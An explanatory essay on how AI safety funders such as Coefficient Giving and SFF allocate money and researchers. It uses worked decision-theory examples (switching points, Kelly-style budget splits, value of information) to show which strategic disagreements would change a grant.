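# Which Disagreements About AI Safety Strategy Should Change Where Money and Researchers Go

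## Who allocates AI safety money and researchers, and what they disagree about

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, whether because people misuse it or because a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The work includes running experiments on how models behave, drafting laws, and training new specialists. AI companies run their own safety teams, and a small number of foundations and rich donors pay for much of the work done elsewhere.

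The people who allocate AI safety money and researchers disagree, often by a lot, about how dangerous AI is, how soon it will become powerful and what would help. Their widest disagreements may have little effect on funding, because people who give very different odds of disaster can still choose the same grants. A narrower disagreement between people who agree on nearly everything else can change where $10 million goes.

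### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the small grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date, puts Coefficient's AI safety giving at $409 million in 2025. That figure adds two public grant lists, one of which ($85 million) covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient's own count for 2025 is $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024.

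The $1 billion figure for 2026 appears to be for AI alone, though it was still a projection in September. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which Coefficient Giving posted that month, says that "over $1 billion" covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organisations into the field). Biosecurity is counted separately, at more than $150 million so far this year. Manifund, however, describes the figure as $1 billion for catastrophic risks in general. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in the whole of 2025.

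| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M |

*Figures from Manifund, several of them estimates.*

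The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that holds 26 per cent of OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued the stake at around $130 billion and reported that the foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion this year across all programmes. Only part of that concerns safety. The foundation lists "AI resilience" alongside life sciences and curing diseases, and resilience includes biological threats, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI. The $250 million figure is Manifund's guess. By 1 November the foundation had still not published a list of the resilience grants it was finalising in June.

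Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, and its $200 million target comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and chooses grants by combining several evaluators' separate valuations. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round, so his money now supports two of the four funders in the table.

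The funders in Manifund's bulletin add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting because funders give through one another. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the total in both years. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so a disagreement between two colleagues can decide whether an organisation grows.

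Much more money may be coming. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and has put 5 per cent of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued that stake at about $74 billion on 23 November. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with about $53 billion. The seven founders have promised 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the prospectus describes those promises as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL.

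Nobody knows how much of this will go to safety. Anthropic has named AI's effect on workers as one focus of its fund and, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Charities for the global poor and for wild animals are also preparing for the same donors. At the 23 November price, the fund, the staff pledges and the match were together worth about $144 billion. Even 1% of that would be $1.4 billion, nearly as much as all the funders in Manifund's bulletin together expect to give this year.

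AI safety funding also depends on the industry that the field is trying to make safe. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Chen (2026) opens *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* with the chance of a crash, a fall of, say, 80 per cent in the leading companies' valuations or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft relayed Claude's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that losing the money might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled.

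### How researchers end up where they are

No single body assigns researchers to problems. AI companies hire some of them and set their questions. OpenAI defends this arrangement in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, arguing that developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models. The company also says that outside teams can pursue ideas that fit no single company's plans, and it committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute created for such teams.

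Training programmes shape who enters the field. BlueDot Impact, which began by teaching AI safety, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, nearly all of them this year. It pays people up to $200,000 to switch careers into AI safety or biosecurity, and Coefficient handed its own career-transition programme to BlueDot in September.

Large grants also move people by creating places to work. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. It also gave Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman an initial $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into safety work. Coefficient approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* shared the institute's call for 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 for September 2027.

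The rest depends on individuals' career choices. Someone with the right background can do research, work in policy, start an organisation or make grants, and Coefficient's staff think the last two are badly short of people. In *help us find founders for new ai safety projects*, they write that most of the activities they would like to see have no significant project behind them, mainly because nobody promising applies. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 hiring post, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year. The post argues that without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

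### Some vocabulary

A reader who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF replied to that hiring post by asking why good organisations still have budget gaps if money is going unspent for lack of grantmakers. The evaluator named five that could absorb an extra $10 million, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the training programme MATS. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that a group may do good work and have a use for more money but still fall below Coefficient's bar for additional funding. The grantmaker added that other groups want to diversify their funders, or are still waiting because staff haven't had time to consider them.

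Much of this exchange is about *marginal value*, meaning the good that the next dollar or researcher would do, given what is already funded. A household's first smoke alarm may save a life, but a ninth adds almost nothing, even if it is just as well made. So two people can agree on how good an organisation is and still disagree about whether to give it more.

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to rain or stay dry this afternoon has a credence of 50 per cent in rain. The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning $200 has an expected value of $2, so it is a poor buy at $3 for anyone who only wants the money.

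A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. Suppose a couple disagrees about whether to buy an old house, and the reluctant partner would agree if an inspection found the foundations sound. Whether the foundations are sound is a crux for that partner, but it may not be for the other, who may care only about the commute.

A disagreement is *decision-relevant* when the parties' views imply different actions for a named decision-maker with named options, and *idle* when they all imply the same action. Suppose two passengers in a taxi disagree about whether the motorway will take 30 minutes or 50. If the back road takes 40 minutes, their disagreement is decision-relevant, because the driver should take the motorway on one view and the back road on the other. If roadworks stretch the back road to 90 minutes, the driver should take the motorway whichever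 passenger is right, so the same disagreement is idle.

### Five kinds of dispute

Most arguments about AI safety strategy are about how likely catastrophe is, when powerful AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, which work helps, or what matters morally.

The most familiar of these disagreements is about how likely a catastrophe is, but people who estimate this do not always mean the same event. One may mean human extinction and another a permanent loss of human control, so part of the gap between estimates of 1 per cent and 50 per cent may come from different definitions.

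People disagree about *timelines*, the probabilities they assign to when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, or automate AI research. Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking reports shorter timelines than before and thinks transformative AI may come within a few years. One team there now plans for it to arrive that soon, while the others plan for a range of earlier and later dates.

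Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. People who expect today's training methods to keep working on much stronger systems will want to refine those methods, while people who doubt this will look for new ones. One reason OpenAI gave for its gift to the Alignment Project was that some research should still matter if the dominant methods do not scale. Others have so little hope of solving alignment in time that they would put stopping AI first.

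People can also disagree about which work helps, and whether a grant does any good at all. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. Someone who expects such restrictions to fail, or to give a less careful developer the lead, would not pay for them. People disagree about political spending in the same way. In *The Flood*, Leicht argued in July 2026 that money from newly rich AI employees could help American politicians take up safety seriously, but that spending it too narrowly and too visibly will provoke opponents and could damage the whole issue. In 2026 SFF's organisers asked outside groups for advice on 30 to 35 proposed grants, under a scheme for cases where people actively disagreed about the balance of good and harm.

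Moral disagreements are the hardest to settle with evidence about AI, because better forecasts of AI progress don't determine how a donor should weigh a child's death from malaria against a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income or wealth, divides its causes into global health and development, animal welfare, and risks to humanity. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have signed that pledge, according to *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* in Spear's. Forbes India's *Change agents* reported that Tuna and Moskovitz have given more to global health than to any other cause. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, includes the welfare of AI systems among its concerns.

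Real recommendations mix several of these kinds, so copying someone else's donations is risky. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025) lists dozens of organisations after three rounds as an SFF evaluator, and warns readers that their priorities and picture of the world could be very different from his.

### Two pairs of grantmakers

Ana and Ben, two invented grantmakers, must decide whether to expand a strong research group now or hold the money for a year. Ana thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, while Ben thinks the chance is 15 per cent. They agree on rough scores for each option. Expanding now does 10 units of good if AI comes soon and 6 if it comes late, because a group needs time to hire and earlier money helps either way. Waiting does 2 units if AI comes soon and 5 if it comes late.

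For Ana, expanding now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, against 2.6 for waiting. For Ben, the values are 6.6 and 4.55. Both expand the group, so the gap of 65 percentage points between their probabilities doesn't affect this choice. Coefficient takes a similar position in its post, saying that most of its work is worth doing even under long timelines. The same gap could well change the decision of a student choosing between a five-year doctorate and a job on a safety team today.

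Carla and Dev agree about almost everything, including timelines. They have $10 million, and can give it either to a political campaign for AI safety laws or to a group that audits AI models. They both think the audits would certainly do 1 unit of good, while the campaign would do 10 units of good if it works and 10 units of harm if it provokes the backlash that Leicht describes. Carla thinks the campaign has a 57 per cent chance of working, which gives it an expected value of 0.57 × 10 − 0.43 × 10 = 1.4, so she funds the campaign. Dev thinks the chance is 53 per cent, which gives 0.6, so he funds the auditors. Their four-point difference changes the decision because the switching point, the probability at which the best option changes, is 55 per cent, which is between their two estimates.

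## How to test whether a disagreement would change the best action

In *What Pragmatism Means*, the philosopher William James (1907) tested arguments that never end by asking what practical difference it would make to anyone if one side rather than the other were right. If it would make none, he thought the dispute was idle. His example was a quarrel among campers over whether a man who circles a tree also goes round a squirrel that always keeps to the far side of the trunk. The man passes north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never gets behind it. The campers agreed about where the man and the squirrel went, so they differed only in what they meant by "going round".

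Few disputes about AI safety are idle in James's sense, because nearly all of them would make a difference to somebody. Even Ana and Ben's dispute, which didn't affect their grant, could matter to a student. A funder needs a narrower test of whether a dispute would change one particular decision.

The test has four steps: name the decision-maker, list their real options, find the best option on each view, and compare the answers. People often skip the first step. The headings of the wiki page *List of disagreements in AI safety* are the questions its compiler considers most decision-relevant, including AI timelines and the probability of doom. But the page doesn't tie these questions to anyone's decision, so a reader can't check the compiler's judgment.

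### A worked example

Suppose a foundation can make one grant this month. Grant A would pay for work on today's AI training methods, and Grant B would pay for training new researchers. Let H be the hypothesis that today's methods will keep working on much stronger AI systems. Grant A does 10 units of good if H is true and 2 if it is false. Grant B does 6 units if H is true and 5 if it is false.

For someone with credence p in H, A is worth 10p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + 8p. B is worth 6p + 5(1 − p), which is 5 + p. The two are equal when 7p = 3, so the switching point is 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

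| Credence in H | Value of A | Value of B | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 | B |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 5.6 | A |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 5.9 | A |

People at 0.6 and 0.9 would both fund A, so their disagreement doesn't change the decision. A gap of the same size does change it when one person is at 0.3 and the other at 0.6, because they would fund different grants.

A quicker way to find the switching point is to divide the loss from wrongly funding A by the sum of the losses from both possible mistakes. Funding A when H is false loses 3 units (2 instead of 5), and funding B when H is true loses 4 (6 instead of 10), so the switching point is 3/(3 + 4). Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, derived this formula for experiments in which volunteers earn money for judging, for instance, which of two objects is brighter. It works for any choice between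 two options when each is better in one of two cases.

In *The Green Book 2026*, its guide to appraising public spending, the UK Treasury tells officials to make a similar calculation by working out "switching values" for their preferred option. A switching value is how far a key assumption would have to change before the option stopped being good value for money, for instance because another shortlisted option became better value. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968) studied the same distance for probabilities in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*. In the grant example, someone whose probability is 0.6 would have to lower it by about 17 percentage points before B became the better grant, and someone at 0.9 by about 47.

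Whether a disagreement changes the best action depends on which options are available. Suppose the foundation hears of grant C, which does 8 units of good if H is true and 4 if it is false, so that it is worth 4 + 4p. C is the best of the three grants for credences between 1/3 and 1/2. Without C, people with credences of 0.45 and 0.6 would both fund A. Once C is available, the person at 0.45 would fund C and the person at 0.6 would still fund A, so their disagreement now affects which grant to fund, even though neither has changed their mind about H.

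C is also a good compromise between the people at 0.3 and 0.6. Neither ranks it first, but it is worth only 0.1 less than B to the one at 0.3 and 0.4 less than A to the one at 0.6. If they fund B and 0.6 is right, they lose 1.2 compared with funding A.

Two people with the same credence in H can still disagree about which option to fund if they assign different payoffs. If someone thinks B does 9 units of good when H is false, rather than 5, their switching point rises to 7/11, or about 64 per cent. At a credence of 60 per cent, this person funds B, while a colleague with the same credence and the original payoffs funds A.

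The parties don't have to settle their differences before they compare the options. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), a World Bank paper about planning for climate change, recommends testing every option under many assumptions and then looking for agreement on what to do, as a general approach. Planners usually agree on assumptions first and then analyse the options, which according to the paper causes gridlock and produces plans that fail when the forecast is wrong. For example, planners choosing between mobile and central clinics for vaccinating children could calculate the cost per vaccination under a wide range of assumptions about where people live and what travel costs them, and see which kind of clinic is usually cheaper, instead of arguing about which assumptions are right.

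Kalra and colleagues' method can give a different result from the four-step test. They look for an option that does well across many futures, which may be nobody's favourite, like C for the people at 0.3 and 0.6. Such an option is useful for reaching agreement, but the disagreement still matters because someone gives up something by accepting the compromise.

### Why some disputes are idle

Sometimes one option is best on every view. For Ana and Ben, expanding the research group is better than waiting whether AI comes soon or late. It is therefore better at every credence in between, and a new estimate of timelines wouldn't change the choice. The agreement between people at 0.6 and 0.9 about grant A is more fragile, because a third colleague at 0.3 would disagree.

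In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published by Asterisk in November 2025, five forecasters from two well-known camps agree on several policies despite disagreeing about how fast AI will progress. The three who co-wrote *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. The two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. All five want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems regularly, and governments to strengthen protections for whistleblowers, so a legislator voting on an audit requirement would get the same advice from both camps.

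Both camps support alignment research, but the *AI 2027* group expects other ways of controlling the strongest systems to fail, so it considers solving alignment extremely important for them. The other two writers put more trust in those other controls. If a foundation has $10 million to divide between alignment and control, it matters who is right, even though both camps think each is worth funding.

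Agreement on goals is even weaker evidence. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that to benefit from AI, humanity needs an environment in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build that environment. People could agree on both needs and still disagree about every grant on a foundation's list.

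A dispute also doesn't change the best action if the disputed quantity multiplies the value of every option equally. If the problem H concerns is twice as serious as the foundation thought, A might do 20 or 4 units of good and B 12 or 10, but the switching point is still 3/7. Winterfeldt and Edwards show that the percentage lost by choosing badly doesn't change either, though the number of units lost doubles. The probability of catastrophe can be such a multiplier. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that the list of safety projects would be much the same whether the probability was 1 or 99 per cent, though a commenter replied that the figure is critical for setting budgets across causes.

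The dispute about seriousness doesn't affect the choice when every option is an AI grant, because the multiplier applies to all of them, but it can once the list includes something else. Suppose the foundation could also give to a malaria charity, which does 7 units of good whatever happens with AI. At a credence of 0.6, A is worth 6.8, so the foundation should fund the charity. If the problem is twice as serious, A is worth 13.6 and the foundation should fund A.

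Finally, the option that one side favours may not be available. If the team behind grant C breaks up, the people at 0.45 and 0.6 will both go back to funding A. Rules can also remove an option. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund couldn't pay for Carla and Dev's campaign because of its ban on political giving, so if the fund were making their choice, their argument about backlash wouldn't affect the decision.

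A disagreement that doesn't change one group's best action now will often change it later, and may already change someone else's. For example, a dispute among Coefficient's staff about which unstarted project matters most may not affect this month's grants, but the answer could affect which project a founder starts.

### When the budget can be split

Most funders divide a budget among several projects, so almost any disagreement changes the best split at least slightly. For example, a funder might have $10 million to divide between two projects, one useful only if H is true and the other only if H is false. If each project has logarithmic returns, every doubling of its money adds the same amount of good, so going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $4 million to $8 million.

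If the first project gets a share x of the budget, the expected value of the split, leaving out a constant, is

p × log(x) + (1 − p) × log(1 − x)

If p is the funder's credence in H and x is the first project's share of the budget, the next dollar does good in proportion to p/x in the first project and (1 − p)/(1 − x) in the second. When these differ, moving money to the project with the higher value does more good. They are equal when x = p, so the first project's best share equals the funder's credence. With $10 million to give, a funder with credence 0.5 gives the first project $5 million, one with 0.6 gives it $6 million, and one with 0.61 gives it $6.1 million.

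Kelly (1956) derived this result in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* for a gambler who gets tips over an unreliable wire and reinvests his winnings. If the track takes no cut, his money grows fastest when he bets on each outcome in proportion to its probability, whatever the odds. Something similar follows for grants. If two people disagree only about whether the first project gets twice as much out of each dollar, the formula gains a constant, p × log(2), and the best split stays the same. So even when a budget can be divided, a few disagreements don't change the best way to spend it.

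Kelly used logarithms because a gambler's winnings compound, but that reason doesn't apply to a foundation, which doesn't get its grants back. The case for using them here is that the best and cheapest opportunities are usually taken first. In a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are roughly logarithmic in any area with many different problems to solve. One of his examples is medicine, where the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has stayed roughly constant while spending has grown exponentially. He expects the rule to fail at the very start and very end of a field, and presents it only as a good first approximation.

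Acting on a credence of 0.6 when 0.5 is right is about as bad as losing 2 per cent of the budget. At 0.5 the two projects count equally, and because log(a) + log(b) = log(ab), any two splits with the same product are equally good. Someone who acts on 0.6 gives $6 million to one project and $4 million to the other, and 6 × 4 = 24. An even split of $9.8 million does about as much good, because 4.9 × 4.9 is also about 24.

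Someone who acts on 0.9 splits $10 million into $9 million and $1 million, and 9 × 1 = 9. Splitting $6 million evenly gives the same result, since 3 × 3 = 9, so this mistake is as bad as losing 40 per cent of the budget.

The general formula covers cases where the right credence isn't 0.5. If p is right and the funder acts on q, the shortfall is

D = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

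Information theorists call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Investing is Compression* (Stiffelman, 2026) shows that D equals the growth a gambler loses by splitting bets in the wrong proportions on a race with one winner. Multiplying a budget by some number adds the logarithm of that number to the budget's value, so with natural logarithms a shortfall of D is the same as losing a fraction 1 − e^(−D) of the money. For the two mistakes above, D is 0.0204 and 0.511, which again gives losses of 2 per cent and 40 per cent.

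| Right credence | Credence acted on | Money in the wrong project | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | $1M | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | $4M | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | $4M | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | $0.9M | 13% |

This loss is a better measure of a disagreement's relevance than the amount of money the disagreement moves. Acting on 0.9 when 0.5 is right misplaces four times as much money as acting on 0.6, but causes a loss about 20 times as large. Misplacing $900,000 in the last row does far more damage than misplacing $1 million in the first, because it takes away nine-tenths of what the second project should have had.

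The same measure helps when a foundation must choose one grant. People at 0.42 and 0.44 are on opposite sides of the switching point between A and B, so their disagreement would redirect the whole grant. But the two grants are almost equally good near that point, and the wrong choice loses only about 1 per cent of the value. Carla and Dev, who are four points apart, would lose 0.4 units out of 1 or 1.4 by choosing wrongly, because their campaign can do so much good or harm.

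Choices close to the best one often lose little. Winterfeldt and Edwards estimated that researchers had rediscovered this pattern "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times" by 1973. They considered a volunteer who earns a fixed sum for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The volunteer should choose whichever answer seems more than 50 per cent likely. If all credences are equally common, setting the threshold for choosing an answer anywhere between 25 and 75 per cent loses at most about 8 per cent of the best possible earnings.

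A large funder may have reason to look into a disagreement that a small one should ignore, because even a small percentage of its budget can be a lot of money. Two per cent of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to give this year, for example, is $20 million. How much to spend on investigating a disagreement depends on the cost of an answer and the chance that it would change the plan.

### When returns are not logarithmic

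AI safety may still be young enough for returns to diminish more slowly than in a mature field. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. It found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones, where four times as many people produce twice as many first-rate contributors. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that counting first-rate contributors is a good way to measure progress.

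With square-root returns, someone at 0.6 should give the first project 69 per cent of the money, and someone at 0.9 should give it 99 per cent. If 0.5 is right, these splits are equivalent to losing 4 per cent and 39 per cent of the budget. The shares are quite different from before, but the 0.9 split is still the worse mistake, and the loss from it is almost the same.

If returns are linear, so that the last dollar does as much good as the first, a funder has no reason to split the money. Kelly describes a gambler in the same position, whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value. If two projects are equally productive when they are useful, the funder should switch between them when the probability that the first is the useful one crosses 0.5, so people who put that probability at 0.6 and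 at 0.9 both give everything to the first.

The amount of money moved is an especially poor guide here. If 0.5 is right, every split has the same expected value, so a funder who acts on 0.9 could move $5 million out of an even split and lose nothing. If 0.4 is right, a funder who acts on 0.6 puts everything into a project worth 0.4 units per dollar when the other is worth 0.6, and loses a third of the value. With logarithmic returns, the funder would lose 8 per cent by making the same mistake.

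A small donor can face a nearly linear choice even when the projects have logarithmic returns. Suppose other funders have already given each of two projects $45 million, and a donor has $10 million to add. A donor at 0.6 would like the totals to be $60 million and $40 million, but even the whole gift brings the first project only to $55 million. That donor therefore gives it everything, as would a donor at 0.9, so their disagreement doesn't change the donation. The same disagreement would matter a lot for a single funder dividing the full $100 million, because if 0.6 were right, acting on 0.9 would be as bad as losing 27 per cent of the budget.

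Some projects need a minimum sum to operate. An institute that has to hire a group of mathematicians together may have no use for a tenth of its budget. Suppose the second project needs at least $3 million of the $10 million, and returns grow with the square root of funding. (The logarithmic formula would treat leaving a project unfunded as infinitely bad, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.) The best choice is then to give the second project exactly $3 million if credence in H is between about 0.60 and 0.77, and nothing if it is higher.

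People with credences of 0.62 and 0.75 therefore make the same grants, while people at 0.75 and 0.79 allocate $3 million differently. If the right credence is 0.75, leaving the second project unfunded loses a little under 2 per cent of the value. If it is 0.95, giving the project its $3 million, as someone at 0.75 would, loses 13 per cent.

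## How much an answer is worth before the money is spent

A foundation choosing between grants A and B could first pay for research into H, the hypothesis that today's AI training methods will keep working on much stronger systems. That research would take money and time that could have gone to the grants, so the foundation needs to estimate how much the answer is worth before funding the research. The *decision value of information* is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. It is zero if no possible answer would change the choice.

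In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the mathematics for deciding whether to collect a sample. Ronald Howard applied it to a business decision in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He was reacting to attempts to use Claude Shannon's theory of communication in other fields. Shannon measured information by probabilities alone, so news that you had lost everything on the stock market would count as the same amount of information as news that you were having whale steak for supper, if the two were equally likely. Howard wanted a measure that also reflected what the news was worth to the person who got it.

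### Perfect information

Grant A does 10 units of good if H is true and 2 if it is false, while B does 6 and 5. At a credence of 0.5 in H, A is worth 6 units and B is worth 5.5, so the foundation plans to fund A. If it could learn for certain whether H is true before choosing, it would fund A if H is true and get 10 units, and fund B if H is false and get 5. The average is 7.5, so the answer is worth 7.5 − 6 = 1.5 units.

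In general, if a is an option, θ is the unknown fact and U(a, θ) is the good that the option does, the value of perfect information is

E[max over a of U(a, θ)] − max over a of E[U(a, θ)]

E means the average over everything the chooser is unsure about. In the first term, the chooser picks the best option after learning θ, while in the second the chooser has to pick a single option before learning it. The first term can't be smaller, because someone who gets an answer for free can always ignore it.

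When there are two options, a quick way to value an answer is to multiply the chance that the current plan is wrong by what it loses when it is wrong. Funding A loses 3 units if H is false, so at a credence of 0.5 in H the answer is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units. At 0.9 it is worth only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The value peaks at 1.7 units at the switching point, a credence of 0.43, and falls to zero for someone who is certain either way.

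Suppose the foundation has $100 million and the good it does grows in proportion to the money it spends. With the answer, $80 million does 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 units of good, the same as $100 million does without it. The foundation should therefore pay at most $20 million for the answer. If returns diminish, the last $20 million would have done less good per dollar than the rest, so the foundation could afford to pay more.

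Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The job could cost the company anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which wins three times in eight and earns 0.75 on average when it wins, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning the exact cost before bidding would add only 1/96 to the expected profit. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it, because the company could bid just below its rival whenever it expected to make a profit at that price.

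The most a funder should pay a clairvoyant is a ceiling on what any real investigation is worth. The company in the example should hire cost accountants only if they charge well under 1/96, however uncertain its costs are. The ceiling is easy to work out because it doesn't depend on how anyone would do the research. This is useful for H, because nobody can observe whether today's methods work on much stronger systems until those systems exist, and any study done now can give only indirect evidence.

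### One unknown among several

A funder is usually unsure about many things and can investigate only some of them. If φ is the quantity it would learn and ψ is everything else, the value of learning φ is

E over φ of [max over a of E(U(a, φ, ψ) given φ)] − max over a of E[U(a, φ, ψ)]

After learning φ, the funder picks the option that is best on average over what it still doesn't know. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, call the expected gain from learning φ the "expected value of partial perfect information". They use it to find out which uncertain inputs to a public health model, such as the share of air pollution that comes from transport, deserve more research.

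Suppose the foundation is also unsure whether the researchers trained under grant B will stay in the field, and thinks both outcomes are equally likely. B does 3.5 units more than its average if they stay and 3.5 less if they leave. At a credence of 0.5 in H, learning whether they will stay is worth 1.5 units, the same as learning whether H is true, but learning both is worth only 1.625 units. A foundation that has paid for one answer should therefore pay very little for the other, even though either alone would have been worth up to $20 million.

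For Howard's company, by contrast, knowing both its cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of what each is worth alone, because the company needs both to be sure of never taking a job at a loss. So a funder can't value a research agenda by valuing each question separately and adding up the results.

### A study that can be wrong

If x is the result of an imperfect study, its value is

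E over x of [max over a of E(U(a, θ) given x)] − max over a of E[U(a, θ)]

Suppose a study gives the right answer about H 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right. A foundation that starts with a probability of 0.5 for H will end at 0.8 or 0.2, and the two are equally likely. At 0.8 it funds A, which is then worth 8.4 units. At 0.2 it funds B, which is worth 5.2. The average is 6.8, so the study adds 0.8 units, and a foundation with $100 million should give up at most $11.8 million for it.

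A foundation that puts the probability of H at 0.9 gains nothing from the same study. In 100 such cases, H would be true in 90, and the study would wrongly come out against it in 18 of them. H would be false in the other 10, and the study would correctly come out against it in 8. If the result is negative, the chance that H is true is therefore 18 out of 26, or 69 per cent. That is still well above the switching point, so the foundation would fund A whatever the study found. A score based only on how far beliefs move would be above zero for this study, even though its decision value is zero.

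| Credence in H | Plan without an answer | Perfect answer adds | Most to pay, of $100M | 80% study adds | Most to pay, of $100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | B, worth 5.3 | 1.2 | $18.5M | 0.54 | $9.2M |
| 0.5 | A, worth 6.0 | 1.5 | $20M | 0.8 | $11.8M |
| 0.6 | A, worth 6.8 | 1.2 | $15M | 0.48 | $6.6M |
| 0.9 | A, worth 9.2 | 0.3 | $3.2M | 0 | $0 |

This study can change the choice only for people whose credence is between about 16 and 75 per cent. For someone at 90 per cent, a study could change the choice only if it were right more than 92 per cent of the time.

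Two weaker studies, each worth nothing alone, could also change the foundation's decision if their errors are independent. In 10 cases out of 100, both would come out against H. H would then be only 36 per cent likely, so the foundation would switch to B. The chance of that switch makes the two studies together worth only about 0.05 units, or half a million dollars out of $100 million.

A funder that can split its budget can benefit from evidence too weak to change which project it favours. If returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier example of two projects, the first project's best share of the budget equals the funder's credence in H. If that credence is 0.9, a negative result from the 80 per cent study would cut the share from 90 to 69 per cent, and a positive one would raise it to 97. The study is then worth up to 7 per cent of the budget. Shannon's measure of information is the right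 one in this case, because Kelly showed that a tip raises a gambler's best growth rate by exactly the amount of information it gives about the result. The same study can therefore be worth $7 million to a funder that splits $100 million and nothing to one that has to put all of it into A or B.

### Choosing without statistical significance

The method has had its widest use in health care. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, applied it to the choice of which treatments a health service should pay for. Medical researchers usually ask whether a new treatment's advantage is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. Claxton argued that this is the wrong test for a health service. Patients have to get one treatment or the other, so the service can't leave the choice open, and *Why health economists do not care about statistical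 significance?*, a blog post on the paper, explains that a wrong choice is equally costly in either direction. The service should therefore compare averages and adopt the new treatment if

K × (average extra health) − (average extra cost) > 0

K is what the service will pay for one more unit of health. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) agree in *Decision curve analysis* that someone forced to decide should take the option with the highest expected value, whatever the p value.

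On this view, uncertainty about the evidence affects whether to pay for more research, but not which treatment to use today. A is the right grant for the foundation now, even though it gives H a probability of only 0.5. Whether to commission a study of H is a separate decision.

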